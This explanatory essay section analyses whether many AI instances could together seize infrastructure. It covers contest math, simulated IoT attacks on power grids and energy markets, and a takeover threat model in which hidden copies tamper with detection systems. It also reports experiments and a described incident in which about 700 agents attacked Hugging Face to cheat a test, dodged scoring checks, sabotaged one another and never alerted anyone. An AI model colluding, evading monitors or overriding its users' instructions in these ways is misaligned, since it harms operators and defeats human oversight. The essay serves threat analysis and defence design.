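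## Could many instances together seize infrastructure that none could take alone?

So far, the defecting instances have taken money from banks, markets and platforms that stayed under other people's control. A large enough group might instead try to take over a whole system, such as a data center or a company. If no instance could do this alone and control is worth having, the gains would compound.

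### Why control can be worth more than the parts

Suppose 1,000 instances work in a data center, and each could steal computing time worth $1,000 before anyone noticed. Their separate thefts would add up to $1 million. But the data center earns its owner $5 million a month, and a group that seized it could collect that income while it stayed in control. If the owner has a chance *h* of regaining control at the end of each month, a group collecting *y* a month can expect *y*/*h* in total. With a 10% chance, that is $50 million, fifty times as much as the separate thefts.

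But if the owner cuts the power after one day, the group collects only about $167,000, less than its members could have stolen separately. It might also earn much less than the owner did, since customers would leave and banks might refuse to pay the income to anyone else.

Controlling infrastructure gives a group of AI instances power as well as income. If the group decides who can use the machines, it can lock out the staff who would stop it and let in more copies of itself. If it also controls the deposits it staked, or the records that would prove its guilt, nobody can collect those deposits afterwards.

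### How the chance of success depends on numbers

The imaginary vault opens with 50 keys and never with 49. Most struggles between attackers and defenders have no such exact threshold, so economists describe them with a *contest success function*, which gives each side's chance of winning based on what it commits. A common version is

chance of success = *n*ᵐ/(*n*ᵐ + *d*ᵐ).

The odds of success are (*n*/*d*)ᵐ, where *n* is the number of attackers and *d* is the defenders' strength, measured as the number of attackers that would have an even chance against them. The exponent *m* determines how much an advantage in numbers matters. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the odds if *m* is 1, quadruples them if *m* is 2 and multiplies them by 16 if *m* is 4. The table gives the chance of success when *d* is 1,000.

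| Attackers | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

If *m* is 1 or less, each extra attacker adds less to the chance of success than the one before. If *m* is greater than 1, each adds more than the one before until the group reaches

*n* = *d* × ((*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1))^(1/*m*),

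and less after that. With *d* at 1,000, returns start to fall at 577 attackers if *m* is 2 and at 880 if *m* is 4. The higher the exponent, the more the curve resembles the vault's sudden threshold.

The exponent also determines how misleading a test of one instance would be. Suppose the prize is $100 million. If *m* is 1, a lone instance has an expected gain of about $99,900, and larger groups gain less per member. If *m* is 2, as in the earlier example of an S-shaped gain, the expected gain is $100 for a lone instance but $50,000 per member for a group of 1,000. If *m* is 4, the expected gain is a hundredth of a cent for a lone instance but about $57,000 per member for the most dangerous group, which has about 1,316 members.

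Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in a survey that economists use contest functions to study conflict, tournaments, lobbying and sports, and that the ratio form can be derived from four different kinds of theory. That makes the ratio form a reasonable starting point, but *m* and *d* must still be estimated for each target, and there are no good estimates for AI instances. In another version, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' numbers instead of their ratio. Two thousand attackers against a strength of 1,000 then have a far better chance than 20 against 10, and each added attacker improves the chance by more than the last until the sides are equal.

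The owner can also strengthen the defenses as the number of instances grows. If *d* rises in proportion to *n*, *n*/*d* stays the same and extra instances no longer improve the attackers' chances.

### Simulated attacks on power grids

Power grids are the best-studied technical example of infrastructure that many small devices might disrupt together. A grid must match supply and demand from moment to moment. A sudden imbalance can overload power lines or make generators disconnect, and each failure can cause others.

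*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who hijacks high-wattage internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switches them on together. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the simulation with a more detailed model of the grid's protective equipment. The device counts in the table assume that each air conditioner draws one kilowatt.

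| Simulation | Extra demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, small model of the western US grid | 30% | about 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues, Polish grid in summer 2008 | 1% | about 210,000 | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand goes unmet |
| Huang and colleagues, large North American region | 1% | about 822,000 | No protective action needed |
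| Huang and colleagues, same region | 10% | over 8 million | Protections cut off 5% of demand and no lines fail |
| Huang and colleagues, same region | 30% | about 24 million | Protections cut off up to 25% of demand, and the grid begins to split but does not black out |

The results differ mainly because grids have automatic protections that cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. With these in the model, Huang and colleagues found that even 24 million air conditioners caused no general blackout. When demand instead fell by 30%, a quarter of the region's generating capacity disconnected, and then the grid stabilized.

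Huang and colleagues also doubt the Polish result. Operators must normally be able to keep the grid running after losing any single power plant or line. Texas, for example, holds at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. If a 1% increase in demand could bring down the modeled Polish grid, they argue, the model probably didn't meet this standard.

Huang and colleagues' reassuring result assumes that operators meet the standard and that the protections work, which hasn't always been true in past blackouts. Other researchers also can't check it on the same grid, because the operator required the team to keep the grid's identity and layout confidential.

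They had also assumed that the hijacked appliances were spread evenly across the region. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) dropped that assumption in a simulation of the New England grid. Evenly spread attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, even with 500,000 devices. Attacks concentrated where the grid was weakest at the time succeeded far more often. Their success rate rose with the number of devices up to about 150,000, each drawing three kilowatts, and then leveled off.

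So 150,000 well-placed devices did more damage than 500,000 scattered ones. A formula that counts only attackers does not account for this, and a designer who counts instances without considering what each can reach would miss it too. Shekari and colleagues also found that changing the grid's protections to cut demand first in the area under attack sharply reduced the success rate, although they say the change needs more testing against ordinary accidents. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes ways to set generators in advance so that such an attack overloads no lines, or so that operators can quickly clear any overloads.

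If a million households each let an AI assistant control one air conditioner, the assistants could together add about as much electricity demand as the smallest attack Huang and colleagues simulated, which did no harm. The kind of access can matter more than the number of instances, and a single instance with an operator's login might be able to cut power on its own. In December 2015, intruders who had broken into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to about 225,000 customers.

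### Damage and profit in electricity markets

A blackout could cost a country billions of dollars and bring the attackers nothing. *V(n)* would then be zero however many devices took part, unless the attackers demanded a ransom or had bet on the damage. A smaller disturbance could be more profitable. In one of Soltan and colleagues' simulations, 5% more demand at peak hours raised the cost of generating power by 20%, because the operator had to buy from expensive reserve plants, whose owners would gain.

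Shekari and Beyah (2020), in *IoT Skimmer*, estimated how much someone could earn this way. Most electricity trades a day ahead, and a second market covers the difference between forecast and actual demand. Appliances that switch on unexpectedly raise the price in the second market, which benefits a company with power to sell. Using a year of data from New York and California, they calculated that a company trading in these markets, such as the owner of 2,000 megawatts of power plants, could make an extra $24 million a year. A hostile state seeking only to cause losses could do $350 million of damage a year.

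SecurityWeek's *High-Wattage IoT Botnets Can Manipulate Energy Market* estimates that with 150,000 devices, a trading company could make $100,000 a day in profit, or a state could cause $2 million a day in damage. It describes attacks on 100 days a year, which would bring the totals to $10 million and $200 million, so the annual estimates are presumably based on more devices or more days.

According to SecurityWeek, the profit is proportional to the number of devices, at about 67 cents per device per day, so the gains are additive. This differs from pushing up a share price while holding contracts on it, where the gain grew with the square of *n* because each new member brought more contracts. Here, twice as many devices raise the price about twice as much, but the company has the same amount of electricity to sell. The gain could grow faster when demand is already close to the grid's capacity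 and each extra unit costs much more than the last. It stops growing when more devices would push demand outside the range of normal forecasting errors, because the operator would then probably notice.

If 150,000 home assistants together raised the price of electricity, the profit would go to whoever had electricity to sell, and the assistants would need a deal with that seller to get a share. A designer should therefore ask who could profit from a defection, as well as what the instances could take directly.

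These figures come from calculations with real market data, not from an attack. *MaMIoT* (2021), a peer-reviewed version of the study, also concludes that such an attack could significantly raise the profits of particular companies. Georgia Tech's *Baking and Boiling Botnets Could Drive Energy Market Swings and Damage* (2020) reports that the researchers couldn't determine whether anyone had already tried one, because household devices lack the monitoring that would reveal it. Shekari and Beyah estimate that countermeasures, such as publishing less detailed market data, could reduce the gain by 80%.

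### The argument that AI copies could take control

Some AI safety researchers think that copies of an AI model could together take over an AI company, and eventually a state. They have no equivalent of the grid simulations, and their case rests on argument, with some support from historical analogies and from the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together to help themselves cheat on a test.

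In one version of the argument, agents inside an AI company start running some copies without permission. These copies tamper with the systems meant to detect them. The company doesn't notice, so it keeps supplying computing power and training more capable models, which the hidden copies recruit. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gradually gains control over what the company does and which models it builds next. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models too, which would give the group a way to seize power over a state.

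The plan works only if every step succeeds. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a 3% chance. At 90% per step, the chance is 59%. A group that hides well early on will also find the later steps easier. Small disagreements about each step can therefore lead to very different conclusions about the whole plan.

### Do the instances have the access they need?

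Companies usually limit what each agent can do, but a group can combine its members' permissions. Suppose a company has ten kinds of permission and gives each instance one at random, and that taking over its data center requires three particular kinds. A group of *n* instances has all three with probability

1 − 3(0.9)ⁿ + 3(0.8)ⁿ − (0.7)ⁿ.

The chance of seizing the infrastructure is zero for one or two instances, 0.6% for three, 25% for ten, 88% for thirty and 98% for fifty. An auditor who checked each instance separately would find that none could do serious harm.

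If the company gives one of the three permissions only to people, the chance falls to zero for a group of any size. The instances would then have to steal that permission or trick an employee into using it for them. A larger group would again have an advantage because it could try to deceive more employees, but it would also have more chances to be caught.

Raj reported that Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, which suggests that a large group could exist inside an AI company. That number doesn't show how many of them could change the company's security systems. To judge whether the agents could seize infrastructure together, outsiders would need to know what permissions they have in combination, which companies seldom publish.

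### Could they keep control?

People can disconnect a data center from the internet or cut its power. The data center also depends on human workers and suppliers for cooling, repairs and new chips. An open takeover would therefore be hard to sustain even if it succeeded at first.

Suppose 2,000 instances attack a data center whose defenders have a strength of 1,000 while they suspect nothing. With *m* at 2, the attack has an 80% chance of success. Once the owner discovers the attack, police, other companies and the electricity supplier can help, which raises the defenders' strength to 5,000. The instances then have a 14% chance of keeping control, so their overall chance of taking and keeping the data center is 11%.

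This is why the more serious version of the argument depends on secrecy. A hidden group doesn't need its own workers or power supply, because the company provides them without knowing whom they serve. Disconnection doesn't help until someone discovers the group, and even then it might fail if copies are also running elsewhere. It could also interrupt important services, so a company whose agents serve hospitals or process payments may hesitate to turn them all off when a warning is uncertain. Power grids avoid such delays by cutting off some customers automatically. AI companies could likewise decide in advance what evidence would trigger a partial shutdown, and which services would continue without the agents.

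Taking over a state would be harder still, because it depends on soldiers, police and officials carrying out orders. In April 1967, a group of Greek army officers seized power overnight, and their regime lasted until 1974. But when rebel troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 and the German government fled, civil servants refused to cooperate, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

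AI could weaken this protection by replacing many of the people who might refuse. But both coups began with officers who already commanded armed men, and AI instances have no such authority unless people give it to them. They might pay or deceive people into helping, but that help would have to continue after others found out who was giving the orders. The historical cases show that cooperation matters, but not how likely an AI group would be to get it.

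### Would control give them anything they value?

The usual argument is that money, computing power and freedom from being shut down are useful for almost any goal, which resembles Arbel and colleagues' point about deposits. This argument applies most clearly to an agent whose goal extends far into the future. Income from a data center next year is useless to an instance that only wants to finish a task within the hour. An agent that wants a high test score may break into a computer to get it and then have no reason to stay.

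The argument for a long-term takeover therefore works only if the copies care about what happens after their own tasks end, or at least help later copies that do. They must also agree on what to do with the power they gain. Shared training might produce such agreement, but it might just as easily produce copies that each want only to complete their own task. Neither the grid simulations nor the history of coups provides evidence about this, so it remains a question for experiments with AI models.

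If the copies do value control, restricting access would almost certainly be cheaper than deterring them with stakes. With *m* at 2 and *d* at 1,000, as in the S-shaped example, a prize worth $10 billion to the attackers would require a stake of $5 million for each instance that could take part.

### Are large plots easier to detect?

Skeptics also point out that each additional conspirator is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each instance independently has a 0.1% chance of giving the plot away before it can act. With *m* at 2 and *d* at 1,000, the chance that *n* instances stay hidden and then win is

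0.999ⁿ × *n*²/(*n*² + 1,000²).

The group most likely to succeed has about 1,000 members and an 18% chance of succeeding. Doubling it to 2,000 reduces the chance to 11%, because the extra strength doesn't make up for the greater risk of exposure. If each instance instead has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, the best size falls to about 193 members and the chance of success to about 0.5%. Better monitoring of individual instances can therefore do much to prevent large plots.

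But this calculation assumes that the instances' mistakes are independent. If a monitor overlooks a certain kind of message from one copy, it will probably overlook the same kind from a thousand. Adding members then barely increases the risk of exposure, so a large group keeps its advantage.

The defenders may also include copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 attackers face defenders with a strength of 1,000, and half of that strength comes from 500 monitoring agents. If the monitors join the attack and each counts as one attacker, the contest becomes 1,500 against 500. With *m* at 2, the attackers' chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%. A company that uses a model to monitor copies of itself should therefore count the monitors as possible attackers and check whether its other defenses could stop the whole group.

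## What do experiments and incidents with many AI agents show?

The calculations for markets, thresholds and contests assume that instances work together well, badly or not at all. Recent experiments have tested how well AI agents work together by putting up to 80 of them on the same task, and in July 2026 about 700 agents took part in a real attack. These agents were looking for software flaws, building programs or trying to pass a test, not stealing money, but the results show when extra copies help one another and when they get in the way.

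### Forty-five agents searching for flaws

In August 2026 Anthropic described a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview identical instructions, a virtual computer each and a shared forum. The copies reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic also ran copies that worked alone, each on a part of the code Anthropic had chosen. The table compares the two methods. Tokens, the word fragments a model generates, measure how much work the agents did.

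| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in the core code | about 133 | 21 |
| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found three times as many flaws per token, but this may not reflect compounding, because they could search anywhere while the independent agents had to search each project's core code. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within it. The 4.9 in the table may understate the coordinating agents' performance there, because it also counts the tokens they used elsewhere.

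To find out whether the gains compound, we would need to know how many flaws one agent finds with the same freedom and 600,000 tokens, a forty-fifth of the group's total. The group found 5.9 flaws per member, so the gains would be compounding if a lone agent typically found fewer than that and saturating if it found more. It could well find more, since it would presumably start with the easiest flaws. Anthropic didn't report such a test or vary the number of agents.

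Both methods found 12 of the same flaws. The group therefore found 57% of the flaws that the independent agents found, while the independent agents found only about 9% of the group's flaws in the core code. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. If each method had picked flaws at random, the same calculation would give about 230 flaws in the core code, with about 90 still unfound. The true number is probably higher, since both methods are likely to find the easy flaws first.

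The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it had not run out of them after 27 million tokens. This doesn't show that adding agents would have increased the total in proportion, because a larger group might have spent more of its time on the same flaws.

Some of the agents built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that groups that do this will eventually outperform uncoordinated searches. Building tools could make gains compound, since 45 agents can use a tool one of them built. But the choice of model also mattered a good deal. A coordinating group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, though it may have used a different number of tokens. The number of flaws is also a poor guide to their value, since two flaws accounted for most of the money in SCONE-bench.

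### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model can waste effort even when there is plenty for all of them to do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a shared program at the same time, and 18 gave their own version of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

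If 30 instances could each empty one account of their choice, and there were at least 30 accounts holding $1,000 each, they could take $30,000. But if 18 chose the same account and the other 12 each chose a different one, they would take only $13,000. A shared list of who takes which account would let them take the full $30,000. The tendency to make the same choice could help when copies all have to do the same thing at once, such as turning the keys to a vault.

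The copies that flooded a job queue were competing for the same limited service, and they wrote programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent this, depending on their instructions and how inclined the model is to cooperate.

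*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven small language models competing for a scarce resource. In each round, every model either tried to use the resource or held back. The resource could serve between one and six models at a time, but the models didn't know its capacity. If too many tried to use it, it overloaded, and those that had held back won the round. Otherwise, those that had used it won.

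When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the models, a mixture of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that decided by tossing a suitably weighted coin. When it could serve more than half, the mixture did better and almost never overloaded it. The crossover stayed close to half in tests with 11 and 15 agents.

Overloads are common when agents move together, because total demand then swings more. The variance of total demand, which measures these swings, is proportional to 7 if seven agents decide independently and to 7², or 49, if they always make the same choice. Johnson's models often split into two groups of three and a single agent, which gives 3² + 3² + 1², or 19. By this calculation, a thousand identical copies could produce a thousand times the variance of a thousand independent agents.

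In one version of the experiment, the resource had room for only one user and overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet some agents won 84.2% of the time. Agents that used the resource could win only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so at least about nine-tenths of those wins must have come from holding back. The high win rate therefore doesn't show that any agent obtained much of the resource.

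Johnson's models are tiny by current standards. They only predicted the next number in a sequence, and a separate program turned that prediction into a choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the mathematical effects of crowding than about how capable agents would behave, although Johnson reports that larger commercial models did even worse in the same game.

### Does a larger team do better work?

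*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, team design and type of task. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to eight copies of a model discussing exam questions. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) studied up to 32 agents assigned to build the same web application.

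| Study | Agents | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One agent or a team | Financial analysis | Success rose from 35% to 63% with the best team design |
| Kim and colleagues | One agent or a team | Planning in the game Minecraft | Success fell from 57% to 17% with the worst team design |
| Li and colleagues | 2, 4 and 8 | Abstract algebra | 61%, 73% and 65% of answers correct |
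| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 32 | Building web applications | Tokens per agent were lowest at about 8, while total tokens kept rising |

Kim and colleagues' agent teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and team designs. Teams were good at financial analysis because one member could read a company's filings while another read the news. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work mostly added messages. Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Similarly, extra attempts in SCONE-bench added less for better models.

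Adding members eventually made some of these teams worse. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams whose members debated one another peaked at a smaller size.

These results can't simply be used as values of *V(n)*. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so larger teams had less for each member. That is a fair way to decide whether a team is worth using, but if a thousand instances defect, each has its own computing budget. Extra instances could therefore add to the total gain even on tasks where these teams did no better than one agent.

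Discussion also takes up a growing share of a team's effort. Kim and colleagues estimated the total number of steps of reasoning and response as

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 steps for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, so the average per agent rises from 8 to 16. By the same formula, doubling a large group slightly more than triples the total. But Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, and instances that each steal from a separate account would need to communicate little.

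Li and colleagues call the pattern in their results an inverted U, because accuracy rises with the first few agents and then falls. The evidence for the exact shape is weak, because they asked only 17 questions on each subject and repeated each test three times. The percentages for algebra therefore correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. In logical reasoning, one large model's accuracy fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight, which would be 14 answers out of 51. The smaller models gained nothing from discussion. To test whether conversation length alone explained the pattern, Li and colleagues padded all the conversations to the same length, and the rise and fall remained.

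Wu and colleagues' optimum of eight agents is the team size at which the average agent used the fewest tokens. The whole team still used more tokens than a smaller one would have, and a single agent would have used the fewest in total. The comparison doesn't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

### How quickly the obstacles can shrink

Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared code. The drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

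Newer models completed most of their changes, but two of them, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, did so mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and completed most of what it started. The games were bad whichever model built them. Still, the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 suggests that crowding may not reliably limit what a large group can do.

Agents have also become better at pooling information. In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent had pointed to the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An attack that depended on combining secrets held by different instances would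 usually succeed with Mythos 5 but often fail with the other models.

Anthropic also tested copies whose users wanted incompatible things. It had three copies of a model each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. They began sabotaging one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement, but 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of those, the copies held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

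Conflicting instructions may therefore be weak protection against a joint attack. The earlier calculations assumed that instances with different owners might fail to agree on how to divide the gains, but a model that will abandon its user's instructions to settle a dispute may reach such agreements more easily.

### When shared mistakes cancel the benefit

Adding agents can improve a group's judgment or leave it no better than guessing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a mathematical model to locate the threshold between these outcomes. The threshold depends on how much information survives when agents communicate, how often they make the same mistakes and how many messages one agent can read.

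In a simple case, agents answer a yes-or-no question in groups of three. Each group passes its majority answer to the next level, where the answers again combine in threes, and so on. If individual agents do only slightly better than chance, their model implies that each level multiplies that advantage by

*γ* × (1.5 − 0.5*ρ*).

Here *γ* is the share of the signal that survives communication, and *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors. *ρ* is zero if they err independently and close to one if they nearly always err together. The group's judgment improves from level to level if the result is greater than one, and gets closer to guessing if it is less than one.

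Suppose agents are right 51% of the time and *γ* is 0.9. If *ρ* is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.26, and after ten levels, which require 59,049 agents at the bottom, the group is right about 60% of the time. If *ρ* is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.99, and after ten levels the group is right 50.9% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data, not live agents, so their results don't give the values of *γ* and *ρ* for a real model. The theory also concerns tasks where the group has to agree on an answer, whereas in many attacks one member only needs to find something that works and show the others.

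### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. Each was supposed to work alone and break into a program using one particular flaw. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks, this was impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat discovered they could leave one another messages.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

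The group formed quickly, with 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message. On July 11, participation in the attack jumped from about 20% of the active agents to more than 90% after one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. In the model of currency attacks with one large trader, other traders also follow when they can see a well-informed trader move first.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One reason is that some agents ran experiments that could end their own work. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scoring works by watching what happens next, but other agents can. Some agents arranged to pass on such information, and the others learned part of how the scoring worked.

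This is the best evidence so far that a group of AI agents can do something its members can't do separately. But it is a judgment about one incident, and nobody ran a lone agent or a group of 50 for comparison. The attack may have needed far fewer than 700 participants. Two agents made the main breakthroughs. One found working passwords and then the first way in, and the other gained control of a server.

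The agents also wasted a good deal of effort. They sometimes overwrote one another's work, and the most active coordinator reported "too many duplicate efforts". That coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was running, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

### What did the agents gain?

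The agents wanted higher test scores, but as far as anyone knows the attack didn't help. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They hesitated to use this method because they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their later work, including the attack, was meant to get around that check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not included one, so the agents could have scored perfectly just by submitting the answers.

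Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control probably shut them down before they could submit their work. They don't know whether the agents would have succeeded otherwise. The attack caused a serious security breach, but the attackers may have gained nothing from it.

The method for producing answers was worth much more, because any number of agents could use it. Stolen money is different, since a dollar that one instance keeps is unavailable to the rest. If one agent's discovery lets every member of a group take something from a separate target, the gains can compound even though the targets are unrelated.

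Suppose that each instance has a 1% chance of discovering a trick that lets an instance take $1,000 from its own customer. If the instances search independently and share what they find, the expected total gain is

*V(n)* = *n* × *g* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ),

where *g* is $1,000 and *q* is 1%.

| Instances | Total if they don't share | Total if they share | Average if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
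| 10 | $100 | $956 | $96 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $63,397 | $634 |
| 700 | $7,000 | about $699,000 | $999 |

At first the total gain grows roughly with the square of *n*, because a larger group is more likely to find the trick and has more members to use it. Once the group is almost certain to find it, the average gain per member levels off just below $1,000. A stake of $1,000 per member is therefore enough to deter a group of any size, if defectors are certain to forfeit it. A test of one instance would suggest that a stake of $10 is enough.

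Shared blind spots would weaken this effect. If either all of the copies found the trick or none did, sharing would add nothing.

### Why so many agents helped and none reported it

Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents leaving the work and the risks to each other, as theory suggests they might. The agents had separate tasks and separate scores, but they usually shared what they found, and some gave up their own chances to help the others. One of OpenAI's researchers noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this cooperation. Even so, it would be risky to assume that instances will act as rivals just because each has its own reward.

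Some of these sacrifices are smaller than they seem. Many agents believed they had already ruined their own chances by looking at an answer they weren't supposed to have. Others then urged them to take on dangerous experiments, arguing that they had no score left to lose. Requiring a deposit from each instance could fail in the same way. An instance that expects to forfeit its deposit anyway has no financial reason to stop, and the rest of the group can give it the riskiest work. Returning part of the deposit to an instance that stops and reports what happened would leave it something to lose.

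The incident also gives some evidence on whether members of large plots report them. Between three and six of the agents considered alerting a person, but none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of reporting the others, the chance of no reports would have been only 5%, so the true figure for each agent was probably below 0.25%. A figure of 0.1%, used earlier for a plot against a data center, would fit what happened, since it gives about a 30% chance of no reports. But copies that think alike don't decide independently, and these agents had neither a reward for reporting nor an obvious way to do it.

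The group's size did cause trouble in another way. Before the main message board existed, other agents had been communicating through the same internal system, and heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on July 7. New agents were communicating again within a day. Monitoring traffic may be a better way to detect a large group than waiting for a member to confess.

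The researchers had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The message counts and the number of participants are probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

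### From test results to money

None of these studies measures how much money a group gains as it grows from one agent to hundreds. SCONE-bench measured simulated thefts in dollars, but with at most eight separate attempts on each contract. The others count flaws, correct answers, completed changes or tokens, and finding ten times as many flaws need not bring in ten times as much money.

The tasks also differ from theft, so the results could overstate or understate what many instances would gain by stealing. In most of the experiments, the researchers told the agents to work on the task, so few had a reason to refuse. Instances asked to steal from their own users might refuse much more often. None of the agents had a deposit to lose, either. But theft from separate accounts can be much simpler than building a game together, so the problems that held back the large teams might not arise.

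A more direct experiment would give 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a model access to a simulated payments firm, with a full computing budget for each copy. Running it with and without messages between copies would separate the effect of coordination from that of acting at the same time. The researchers would record how much money the copies withdrew and divide it by the number that took part. They would also need to repeat each test many times with different instructions and documents, because if all the copies make the same choice, a run with a thousand may provide little more evidence about how often they defect than a run with one.
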